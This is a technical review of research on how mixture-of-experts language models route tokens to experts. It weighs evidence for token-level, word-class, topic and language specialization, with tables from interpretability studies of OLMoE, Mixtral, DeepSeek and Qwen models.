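OpenMoE's experts specialized most clearly by token. The router sent "ed" mostly to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or formed part of "led", and it was similarly consistent with "an" as a word and as the start of "another". One expert's ten most frequent tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had". Xue and colleagues call this context-independent specialization and conclude that the model routes by token identity instead of higher-level meaning.

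These charts add up all the occurrences of a token, so they can show a strong average preference but not how much individual occurrences vary. Hayashi and colleagues object that Xue and colleagues, who developed OpenMoE, never directly compared the same token in different contexts and reported only one layer. Xue and colleagues did look at other layers, but saw no significant differences.

Hayashi and colleagues compared expert choices in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B across two versions of a program that branched from the same point. Just after the split, positions where both versions had the same token shared about 5.9 of their 8 experts. After 200 more tokens, when the contexts had diverged, such positions shared about 3.6. That is still far above chance, so token identity matters, but a large part of the choice depends on context. The test used only 20 pairs of branches, and the two versions rarely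 had the same token at the later positions.

Xue and colleagues also found that token preferences form early. The experts used for "ed" and "an" hardly changed between saved versions of the model, even though the share of code in the training data fell from over half to a fifth or less and the training task changed. They propose that once an expert has been trained on a token, sending that token elsewhere raises the prediction error, so training restores the original routing. They think the routing was probably settled in the warm-up phase at the start of training, but the saved versions they released are 200 billion tokens apart, too far apart to confirm this.

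Muennighoff and colleagues used saved versions of OLMoE to measure how many of a token's eight experts early in training were the same as at the end. The match had already reached about 60% after 1% of training, compared with 12.5% for random routing, and about 80% after 40% of training. The first layer settled most slowly. This fits poorly with the idea that routing settles early because it follows token identity, since the first layer has had the least chance to add context.

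Early routing can settle without reflecting anything useful about the text. Fan and colleagues froze some routers at their random starting weights and trained the rest of the model. Perplexity on English web text was 22.687, almost the same as the 22.632 with learned routers. When they gave the router new random weights at every step, perplexity rose to 26.879. An expert apparently needs to consistently receive similar tokens, whatever the basis for grouping them. A frozen router can still end up sorting tokens meaningfully, because training can change the tokens' hidden states to suit the router.

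### Predicting word class from a token's route

Researchers who inspect top tokens by hand can pick striking examples. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, instead tested six models systematically on 5,000 English sentences (116,379 tokens) in which every word had a label such as noun, verb or punctuation.

For each word class and layer, the study calculated the share of the class that went to the k experts that handled the most of it, where k is the number of experts the model picks per token. It then averaged this share over layers and 13 word classes. An even spread across experts would give k divided by the total number of experts.

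They also compared the mix of word classes each expert received with the mix in the whole text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over classes c of [ p(c | expert) × ln( p(c | expert) / p(c) ) ]

This measure is 0 if an expert receives the same mix as the whole text, and it grows as the two mixes diverge. The last column of the table shows how accurately a small neural network could predict a token's word class from the list of experts the token passed through.

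| Model | Experts chosen | Share handled by top k | Even share | Average KL | Accuracy from route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.21 | 86% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.23 | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.60 | 89% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.60 | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.73 | 82% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.53 | 75% |

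Every model distributed word classes unevenly across its experts. Punctuation was the most concentrated of the four classes highlighted for Phi-3.5-MoE. In one layer, two of the model's 16 experts handled 84.5% of the punctuation, while the highest shares for nouns and verbs were about 61%.

As with domains, comparing each expert's use with an even spread across experts makes those used often for all kinds of tokens look specialized. In one layer of Qwen3.5, Hayashi and colleagues found that one expert was among the eight chosen for 67% of tokens. The KL figures avoid this problem by comparing the mix of tokens within each expert, and they still show specialization.

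Guessing each word's most common part of speech, without any routing information, is right 91% of the time, which is better than predicting it from routes. Antoine and colleagues reply that their network receives only the route, not the word, but the route may reveal the word. Nuriyev and Kulp, as described by Hayashi and colleagues, recovered 91.2% of input tokens from expert choices alone. If a route identifies "table", a network could predict a noun from it even if the router is insensitive to grammar. A better test of syntax would use words such as "record", which can be a noun or a verb, and check whether the route changes with the grammar.

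The accuracies may also understate how much information the routes contain, because the network received expert numbers as quantities even though they are only labels. The study traced only input text, not text the models generated.

In 2026, Silvestre Lopez compared OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE and concluded that their experts specialize mainly in content words, function words, punctuation and capitalized tokens. Specialization was strongest in the early and late layers. The expert most specialized by topic received only 1.6 to 2.3 times the share it would get if tokens were spread evenly across experts.

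For the same three models, the word-class shares in the table are 3.9 to 5.8 times the even share. This suggests that experts specialize more by word class than by topic, although the two studies used different categories and methods. But a factor of 2.3 for topic is not negligible, since one expert in an OLMoE-sized layer would handle 29% of a topic's tokens instead of 12.5%.

### Vocabulary and topic

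Topic labels, unlike word classes, apply to whole passages, including the commas, articles and common verbs that occur in any text. These common tokens dilute any measure of topic preference, so an expert can receive every specialist term and still have a low topic score. Suppose 10% of the tokens in medical text are medical terms, and one expert in an OLMoE-sized layer receives all of them, along with an even 12.5% share of the other tokens. It would handle 10% + 0.9 × 12.5% = 21% of the tokens in medical text, only 1.7 times the even share.

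An expert that responds to particular tokens can also be mistaken for a specialist in a domain. In OpenMoE, the router sent most math and code tokens to expert 21. The expert's most frequent tokens include "=", "and" and the line break, and Xue and colleagues attribute its apparent preference for math and code to how often these tokens occur there. If it responds to the tokens themselves, it also processes "and" in novels and news reports. Fine-tuning on code would then change an expert that the model uses all the time for ordinary prose.

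Muennighoff and colleagues found a similar case in OLMoE, whose experts show stronger domain preferences than Mixtral's. One expert in layer 7 often receives terms such as "GHz", "median" and "PCR". The router sends it tokens from both scientific papers and code, but rarely from books, apparently because books contain fewer measurements.

Other experts in the same layer group words that belong to one topic but not to one word class. One expert is the first choice for 98% of occurrences of "Jesus", 90% of "God", 81% of "pray" and 80% of "Holy". These include nouns, a verb and an adjective, so syntax does not explain the grouping. This expert sorts by both vocabulary and topic, so evidence of either kind of sorting does not rule out the other. In later layers, the choice of expert depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read, which also complicates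 the idea of routing by token.

A route that predicts a token's word class may also predict its topic, which Antoine and colleagues did not test. In OLMoE, a token passes through eight experts in each of 16 layers, and those 128 choices can carry both kinds of information.

To separate vocabulary from topic, researchers have to hold the words fixed and change the subject. The "apple" example from gpt-oss-20b did this for one word. Zhou and colleagues did it more broadly by comparing only tokens that occur in all their domains. This reduced the difference between domains, so vocabulary accounts for some of it, but most of it remained. However, their measure tracks neurons inside the experts, and they report separately that it captures more than routing alone. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* examined the routing of a fixed token and found signs of the particular problem, the kind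 of task, and the amount of reasoning requested.

The choice of domains also matters, because the Pile divides text by source, and a source such as StackExchange covers many subjects. If one expert handled chemistry and another law, a source that contained both could still use the two experts evenly. *RouterInterp* (2026), which repeated the Pile analysis on a newer model and found a similar result, notes that the relevant domains could each span several subsets, but that under many plausible divisions by meaning, at least some subsets should still differ in their expert use. Mixtral's near-absence of differences between subsets is therefore evidence against broad subject specialists, but not against experts for narrower topics.

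### Doubts about the older models

Mixtral may be a special case. Xue and colleagues, citing a social media post, suggest that Mistral AI made it by upcycling, which means copying a trained dense model's feed-forward networks to create the experts and then training further. The dense model would be Mistral 7B, which has the same architecture apart from the experts. Muennighoff and colleagues make the same conjecture and argue that experts with identical starting weights may not diverge easily. Wang and colleagues also think upcycling is the likely reason for Mixtral's weak specialization. None of them offers direct evidence of how Mistral AI trained the model.

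If Mixtral was upcycled, as conjectured, that weakens the evidence that experts sort by syntax as well as the evidence that they don't sort by topic. Xue and colleagues found that Mixtral lacked the strong token preferences they saw in OpenMoE and DeepSeek-MoE, and its word-class preferences are among the weakest in the part-of-speech study. An upcycled model might have experts that resemble one another by any measure. But DBRX scores about as low as Mixtral on the word-class measures. Both models send each token to a quarter of their experts, so coarse routing could explain the weak specialization without any upcycling.

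Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE had too little training for its routers to learn to use context. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with more than 5 trillion for OLMoE. This version of OpenMoE scored 26.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the stability of OpenMoE's routing is evidence against it. Its token preferences barely changed over hundreds of billions of tokens, so they might not have changed much with more training. More training would also not have removed the effect of OpenMoE's micro-batch balancing.

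## Evidence that experts sort by domain and meaning

Most of the evidence that routers sort by subject comes from models whose experts are smaller and more numerous than Mixtral's. Besides counting which tokens reach which expert, researchers have kept a word fixed while changing its meaning, and have switched experts off to see which abilities the model loses.

### Papers, code and web pages in OLMoE

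Muennighoff and colleagues measured the share of each domain's tokens that reached each expert in OLMoE. Under uniform routing, every share would be 12.5%. The first expert in layer 0 received nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv's scientific papers, and many other experts were well above or below 12.5% on specific domains. In layer 7, tokens from arXiv papers and GitHub code often went to the same experts. The load was much more even on C4, a broad crawl of web pages. In Mixtral, every expert's share stayed close to the 25% expected under uniform routing in all layers and domains.

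The load-balancing loss roughly summarizes the same contrast. With 64 experts and eight chosen per token, a perfectly even spread gives a loss of 8. After pretraining, OLMoE's loss was 9.09 on C4, 13.85 on GitHub code and 14.48 on Wikipedia. The model used its experts almost evenly on C4's mixed web text but relied more heavily on some of them for the two narrower sources.

The arXiv expert in layer 0 is hard to explain by token identity alone. Scientific papers, like other text, are full of commas and words like "the". If the router ignored context and sent nearly all of these tokens to one expert on arXiv, it would do the same in other domains, but the even load on C4 suggests that it didn't.

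But the expert does not handle only arXiv text, as isolation would require. ArXiv supplied about 21 billion of the 4,060 billion tokens in OLMoE's training data, or 0.5%. If this expert handled an average share of all tokens, arXiv papers would make up only about 4% of the tokens it processed.

Muennighoff and colleagues also measured vocabulary specialization, the share of a token's occurrences for which a given expert is the first choice. Uniform routing would give 1.6%. One expert in layer 7 was the first choice for 95% of occurrences of "Iraq", 90% of "Lebanon" and 86% of "Egypt". Another was the first choice for every occurrence of "Sunday", "Christmas", "Olympic" and "rugby" in the sample. A third was the first choice for 91% of occurrences of "brother", 78% of "daughter" and 70% of "husband", and was among the three most used experts in that layer for books. The highest percentages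 may rest on few examples, since the analysis included any token that appeared at least ten times.

These groups follow meaning more than grammar, but they are still groups of words. Muennighoff and colleagues consider vocabulary and domain specialization closely linked.

### DeepSeek's comparison of balancing methods

DeepSeek tested whether the balancing method affects how strongly experts sort by domain. It compared two models with 16 billion parameters, one trained with a loss that balances load within each text sequence and one trained with the bias method, which balances load over whole batches. For three domains from the Pile, it divided each expert's load by the load it would have under an even split. This is the preference ratio if the experts are about equally busy overall. The model trained with the bias method had stronger domain preferences.

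The bias method uses a different mechanism from the loss and also balances over more text. To separate these two differences, DeepSeek trained smaller models with a balancing loss calculated over the whole batch. At 1 billion parameters, the validation loss was 2.258 with balancing inside each sequence and 2.253 with either batch-wide method. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 2.085 and 2.080. The benefit to prediction therefore seems to come from balancing over more text, as Qiu and colleagues also found. DeepSeek attributes the benefit to experts being free to specialize, but validation loss does not measure specialization.

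Domain preferences also cause a practical problem. DeepSeek warns that the load across experts can become uneven when users' requests shift towards a different domain, which would not happen if routing ignored subject matter. To cope, DeepSeek runs redundant copies of experts.

### One word with two meanings

Papers, code and novels use different words, so none of these results fully rules out the possibility that experts sort by vocabulary. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff et al., 2025) reports two experiments designed to address this possibility.

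The first experiment used about 1,000 pairs of sentences from the Words in Context benchmark. Both sentences in a pair contain the same target word, with either the same meaning or different ones. In one pair with different meanings, the word is "carry", and one sentence is about carrying camping gear while the other is about sound that carries over water. Olson and colleagues put each sentence in a prompt that asked for a definition of the target word, and began the model's answer with a fixed phrase that ended in that word. They counted how many experts the two sentences shared in each layer.

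To compare models with different numbers of experts, they corrected for chance:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of experts two tokens have in common, k is the number chosen per token and N is the total. Two random choices share k²/N experts on average, so the score is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical choices. DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts, so two tokens would share 0.25 experts on average by chance. If they share six, the score is 5.75/7.75 = 0.74.

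A router that responded only to token identity would score equally high whether or not the meaning changed. All six models scored higher when the meaning stayed the same (p < 0.001). They included both sizes of Mixtral, so even a model with no clear subject specialists routes partly by meaning. Word class can't explain the camping example either, since "carry" is a verb in both sentences.

The surrounding words could still explain the first experiment's result. Two sentences that use "bank" in its financial sense probably share more vocabulary than a financial sentence and one about a river, and attention brings that vocabulary into the hidden state. The second experiment therefore replaced one word and kept the rest of the sentence fixed. For example, it replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with either "splendid", which preserves the meaning, or "notable", which does not.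 The closer substitute shared more experts with the original in all six models (p < 0.0001). This result could instead come from the words themselves, because similar words may have similar embeddings before the model considers any context. Neither explanation accounts for both results, so together the experiments make a good case that routing responds to meaning.

The effect is small, however, with scores differing by only a few hundredths. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.05 would mean sharing about 0.4 more experts out of eight. The effect was largest in the middle layers and generally grew with model size, though Llama 4 Scout was an exception. Six models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of other design differences.

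Olson and colleagues also looked for patterns of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that decomposes a model's activations into directions that each tend to represent one concept. One direction was active on "Wait", "probably", "bet" and "attempt", which suggests doubt or double-checking, and the router sent these tokens most often to a small set of experts. Double-checking can occur in any subject, so this hints that routers can respond to something closer to a disposition. However, this is a single qualitative example, and the router might be responding to the words themselves.

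### Identifying the task from its routing

Weak preferences may be easier to detect across a whole prompt than in one expert. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, gave an instruction-tuned OLMoE 20 prompts each for code, math, stories and factual questions, and had it generate 32 tokens per prompt. A prompt's routing signature lists the share of each layer's expert choices that went to each expert, giving 1,024 numbers for 16 layers of 64 experts.

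The average cosine similarity between signatures was 0.84 for prompts of the same kind and 0.62 for prompts of different kinds. Avinash also simulated random routing with the same total load in each layer. The similarity under random routing fell between these two values, so load balancing alone does not explain the difference. A simple linear classifier identified the kind of prompt from its signature 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

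Vocabulary could again explain the result, since the classifier may be detecting semicolons and digits through the experts that process them. The separation was weakest in the early layers and strongest around layer 13, which suggests that context contributes too. But Avinash tested only one model on 80 prompts and did not change any experts. He does not claim that individual experts correspond to recognizable skills.

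### Raising and lowering the weights of experts

If a domain depends on certain experts, changing their influence should change the model's performance. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) tested this in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. Its three "domains" were grade-school math, the MMLU exam, and recognizing emotions in dialogue from a television show.

They identified domain experts by the score

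S = (1 − H) × A

where A is how often the router picks the expert on a domain's inputs and H is an entropy term that measures how uncertain the router is about it. Driver experts are those with a large effect on the output. To find them, Hu and colleagues slightly changed the routing scores and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. The two groups can overlap. Most of the experts that the models used were in neither group and showed no clear domain preference.

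Hu and colleagues then multiplied the chosen experts' router scores by a factor such as 1.2 to raise their influence or 0.8 to lower it. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Task | Model | Unchanged | Domain experts raised | Domain experts lowered | Driver experts raised | Driver experts lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Mixtral | 51.4 | 54.6 | 44.1 | 56.9 | 43.1 |
| Emotions | DeepSeek-MoE | 60.8 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 51.5 |
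| Emotions | Qwen1.5-MoE | 61.3 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 64.3 | 50.3 |
| Math | Mixtral | 80.1 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 75.2 |
| Math | DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 86.8 | 75.8 |
| Math | Qwen1.5-MoE | 81.2 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 75.0 |
| MMLU | Mixtral | 63.2 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| MMLU | DeepSeek-MoE | 47.6 | 48.7 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| MMLU | Qwen1.5-MoE | 60.1 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 61.1 | 59.1 |

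Raising the domain experts' weights always increased accuracy, and lowering them always reduced it. The drop was largest for emotions, at 5.5 to 7.3 points, and smallest for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects rather than a single domain.

These results show that the chosen experts affect the task, but not that they are specific to it. The table compares each change only with the unmodified model. Showing that an expert is specific to math would require evidence that lowering its weight harms math more than it harms other tasks, and harms math more than lowering the weight of an equally active expert does. The score S doesn't show specificity either, because it uses data from one domain at a time, so an expert that is active in every domain could score highly in all three. In math, raising the weights of domain experts and raising those of driver experts also gave identical accuracies to four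 decimal places in all three models. The two groups may have contained the same experts, or the table may contain an error.

### Experts for particular languages

The clearest evidence that switching off experts can harm one kind of text and spare others comes from languages. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks 8 of 128 experts per layer. For each expert that a language used often, they calculated

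W = p(expert | language) / sum over all languages of p(expert | language)

An expert is exclusive to a language if W exceeds a fixed threshold. The early and late layers had many exclusive experts and the middle layers had few. Related languages and languages with similar scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Chinese and Japanese, also used similar experts.

Chen and colleagues then prevented the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers. They tested the model on math problems in eight languages and measured its accuracy and how consistently it answered in the language of the question. The table shows the results for six of the languages, in percent.

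| Language | Accuracy, unchanged | Early experts off | Middle experts off | Late experts off | Language consistency, unchanged | Consistency, late experts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
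| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Without its early Swahili experts, the model misunderstood Swahili problems and its accuracy on them fell by 48 points, while its average accuracy in the other seven languages fell by only 1.6. Without the late French experts, it still solved the French problems but mixed in other languages. Its consistency in the other languages hardly changed. Writing in French thus depends on a limited set of experts that aren't necessary for solving the problems.

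English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts, yet switching off the English ones had almost no effect, presumably because other experts could take over. So a routing preference doesn't prove that a behavior depends on the expert. The weak effect in the middle layers is also hard to interpret, because those layers had fewer exclusive experts to switch off.

Languages are also unusually easy to separate, because each has its own vocabulary. The early experts may respond to Swahili tokens and the late ones to the French tokens the model is about to produce. Sorting by vocabulary would be enough to isolate a domain whose vocabulary is distinctive. But medicine and finance share most of their words with everyday English, so the same method might separate them much less cleanly.

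Sharing experts in the middle layers seems to help. When Chen and colleagues raised the scores of shared experts associated with English in those layers, accuracy on another set of math problems rose from 52.8% to 60.0% in Swahili and from 80.8% to 82.7% on average over six languages. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports that steering the model towards experts it uses for English raised accuracy in Bengali from 77.6% to 82.4%. The model appears to solve the problem largely with experts that several languages share, so an unwanted behavior learned from English examples could also depend on them and appear in other languages.

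### The same few experts in every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that domain specialization is much weaker than researchers commonly believe. They grouped the MMLU exam's subjects into nine domains, such as math, biomedicine and law, and ranked the experts in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B by their average softmax value in each domain. To identify each layer's "standing committee", they took the experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of domains and removed any that another expert beat on both average rank and consistency of rank.

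Each committee had one to five experts. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the total routing weight, compared with 6.25% under an even split. Five of 128 experts received 67.0% in one layer of Qwen3, and two of 64 received 29.7% in a middle layer of OLMoE. In OLMoE, the top eight experts for two different domains had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.87, or about 7.5 experts in common.

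This seems to contradict the domain preferences that Muennighoff and colleagues found in the same model, possibly because Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question, while Muennighoff and colleagues counted all tokens. Exam prompts often end with the same words, such as a cue for the answer, whatever the subject. If these did, the hidden states at the last token would be very similar across the nine domains, and the router could pick the same experts there even if it was sensitive to subject elsewhere.

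As a check, Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text from ten languages, sorted into four groups. They again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the routing weight, but the members were mostly different. Of the 14 layers reported for both datasets, the two committees share one expert in eight layers and none in six. Committees that are stable across exam subjects therefore still change with the kind of text. Part of the mismatch may come from the selection rule, which is sensitive to small changes. When the researchers set k to 6 instead of 8 in OLMoE, only 39% of the original members remained.

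Suppressing the committee experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut accuracy on MMLU from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and raised the share of unanswered questions from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model lost more than subject knowledge, and may have lost part of its ability to give an answer in the expected form. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with suppressing random experts or experts used equally often.

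They also found that committee members often process question words, question marks, "the" and "in", while chemical symbols and financial terms spread over many other experts. This fits a division in which a few experts handle what is common to all text and others handle specialist content. If so, fine-tuning on medical questions would train both groups, because medical questions also contain "which" and "the".

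Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *MoE Lens*, studied DeepSeekMoE, which picks 6 of 64 routed experts for each token. They found that a few experts handled more than half of the routing decisions in each specialized domain, while most showed little domain-specific activity. This is compatible with specialization, since the most-used experts can differ between domains.

They also compared each layer's output using only the highest-weighted routed expert with its output using all six. The cosine similarity reached 0.95 in some layers, and using one expert raised perplexity by only 5%. The similarity overstates how alike the experts are, because both outputs include the hidden state that the experts add to. For example, if the hidden state is (10, 0) and two experts add (1, 1) and (1, −1), the results are (11, 1) and (11, −1). These have a similarity of 0.98, although the vectors the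 experts added have a similarity of 0. The perplexity result is better evidence that the other five experts contribute little to ordinary prediction.

### How routing can reveal a domain that has no experts of its own

A classifier can recognize a domain from routing even if every expert processes mostly text from other domains, because it can add up many weak preferences. For example, if one expert in each of OLMoE's 16 layers received 15% of math tokens and 12.5% of all others, these 16 experts would receive a total of about 1,200 tokens from a 500-token math text and 1,000 from any other text of that length. If the routing choices were independent, the standard deviation would be about 30 tokens, so a cutoff at 1,100 would almost always classify the text correctly. Real choices are not independent, so the separation would be less clean. If math made up 10% of all text, 88% of the tokens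 processed by each of these experts would still not be math.

The combination of experts used can reveal a domain even when no single expert is used more for one domain than another. The next example has two layers with two experts each, and each token goes to one expert per layer (k = 1).

| Expert in layer 1 | Expert in layer 2 | Share of medical tokens | Share of code tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
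| A | C | 50% | 0% |
| A | D | 0% | 50% |
| B | C | 0% | 50% |
| B | D | 50% | 0% |

Each expert receives half of the medical tokens and half of the code tokens, so every preference ratio is 1. Yet the pair of experts a token passes through always identifies its domain.

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) reports that real models resemble this second example. Its method splits each hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that does not. In six models, individual experts handled unrelated kinds of tokens, but paths through several layers grouped tokens by their function, even across languages. A colon, for example, took different paths depending on its role in the text.

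In the two-layer example, fine-tuning on medical text would train all four experts, and each of them also processes half of the code. So although a monitor could detect medical text perfectly from its route, an engineer could not limit the training to experts that code never uses.

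## What single experts and their neurons hold

An expert that processes both medical text and code might use different neurons for each. Routing statistics cannot show this because they record only which tokens reach an expert. Researchers who looked inside experts in 2026 found few that match a broad subject, but they disagree about whether a single expert does one job or many.

### Neurons with several meanings

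A neuron that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons, called a direction.

For example, two neurons can store three concepts as the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of the neurons' values with a direction measures how strongly that concept is present. If only A is present, the values are (1, 0), and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If A and B occur together, the values add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the signals for A and B are each half as strong as they would be alone. This loss is called interference, and it does little harm if A and B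 rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Olson and colleagues used on DeepSeek-R1, is a separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list z, sets all but the largest few entries to zero, and reconstructs x from what remains:

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) + c )

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, and because only a few can be active at once, each feature tends to represent one concept. One such autoencoder for OLMoE has 32,768 features, and 32 of them are active on each token.

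### One task per expert

*The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, compares neurons in six mixture-of-experts models with those in six dense models. It covers 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific papers), 20 elements of code, and 10 surface properties of text such as capital letters.

For each concept, Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it. They picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples, trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, and tested it on the quarter of the tokens they had held back. The score was

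F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of true examples it finds. A high score with k = 1 means a single neuron is enough to identify the concept.

In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often did almost as well as 64. Single neurons in the dense models did much worse in all four categories. OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token.

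However, the method favors mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and any expert, so their search covered about 1.05 million neurons in OLMoE but only 352,000 in OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert's classifier only on tokens that the router sent to that expert. If 90% of those tokens were verbs, a classifier that always answered "verb" would score 0.95. Some of the apparent clarity may therefore come from the router's sorting rather than the neurons.

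The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. Mixtral, which picks 25% of its experts for each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks about 6%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that sparser routing is the cause. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) offers some support, from small artificial models, for a link between selective routing and monosemantic representations. Experts that represented more features monosemantically were generally active less often on arbitrary input but much more often when their own features were present.

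Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. Because a chosen expert can still output almost nothing, they measured the size of what each expert adds to the hidden state, g_i × ‖E_i(x)‖, and collected the 40 passages where this value peaked highest. They gave a language model 20 of these passages and the tokens the expert made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label. To test the label, they had a language model use it to tell 10 of the remaining passages from 10 that belonged to other experts in the same layer. Most labels for experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3 scored above 0.8.

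The labels mostly describe narrow operations. One OLMoE expert completes chemical names, an ERNIE expert predicts what follows words like "and" and "or", and a Qwen3 expert responds to mentions of Iran's provinces, counties and districts. A few come closer to covering a domain, such as an OLMoE expert that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write new sentences based on them. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for instance, "the" should activate the expert, which should then make "room" more likely. They tested 30 OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each and estimated how much each expert in the layer directly raised the target word's score. In most cases the labeled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped the labeled expert 80% of the time.

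These figures are weaker evidence than they look. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any chosen expert that raises the target's score at all will rank in the top eight. An average OLMoE expert is also absent from 87.5% of tokens, so an 80% absence rate on unrelated sentences is close to chance. The router's consistent choice of the expert on matching sentences is more useful evidence, but Herbst and colleagues did not switch the experts off in this test, so it doesn't show that the model depends on them.

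### An expert that closes brackets

One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX brackets, and its label received a perfect score. Herbst and colleagues compared the tokens this expert receives, and the tokens it makes more likely, with the averages for its layer. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

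| Number of clusters | Tokens received | Tokens made more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 |

One OLMoE expert receives almost the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer, but it promotes a narrow set of brackets. Another mostly receives connecting words such as "and" and "of", but promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "spell".

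Across OLMoE's late layers, output specialization was likewise much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform precise tasks rather than cover broad subjects. But finer categories tend to raise the measure whatever an expert does, which explains part of the difference. The 10 coarse clusters also don't seem to correspond to subjects. The paper's example of one is a group of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", while economics appears as a cluster only in the 1,000-cluster version. A low score with 10 clusters is therefore weak evidence that experts don't specialize by subject.

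The failed labels suggest that some experts have more than one function. One OLMoE expert got a label about abbreviations because 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.", but it also completed words such as "Answers" and "jungle", file paths and web addresses. Even a successful label covers only an expert's most extreme cases. An average OLMoE expert would process 250,000 of the 2 million tokens that Herbst and colleagues searched, but its label is based on 40 passages.

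### Many unrelated jobs per expert

*RouterInterp*, by Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, starts from the fact that text contains far more fine-grained categories, or micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must serve several. Medicine, for example, includes the micro-domains of anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert's micro-domains are similar and add up to a coherent subject. Lasy and colleagues favor the superposed specialization hypothesis, in which they are largely unrelated.

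Their main argument is that experts combine unrelated subjects because this limits interference. In the two-neuron example, A and B weakened each other only when both were present. Anatomy and diseases often come up together, so they would interfere if one expert handled both. Diseases and electronic components rarely come up together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Lasy and colleagues add that load balancing over small batches also encourages experts to combine unrelated subjects, because it spreads each subject across many experts.

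By this argument, training might favor unrelated combinations, but it could also favor grouping similar micro-domains, since they may need similar calculations. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need.

To test the hypotheses, they looked for the sparse autoencoder features that lead the router to choose each expert. They defined an expert's margin as

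margin_i = s_i − (the k-th highest score among the other experts)

The router chooses expert i when this margin is positive. Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each active feature raised the margin, and ranked highest the features that raised it mainly on tokens the expert received. They then had a language model describe each expert's top 20 features, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

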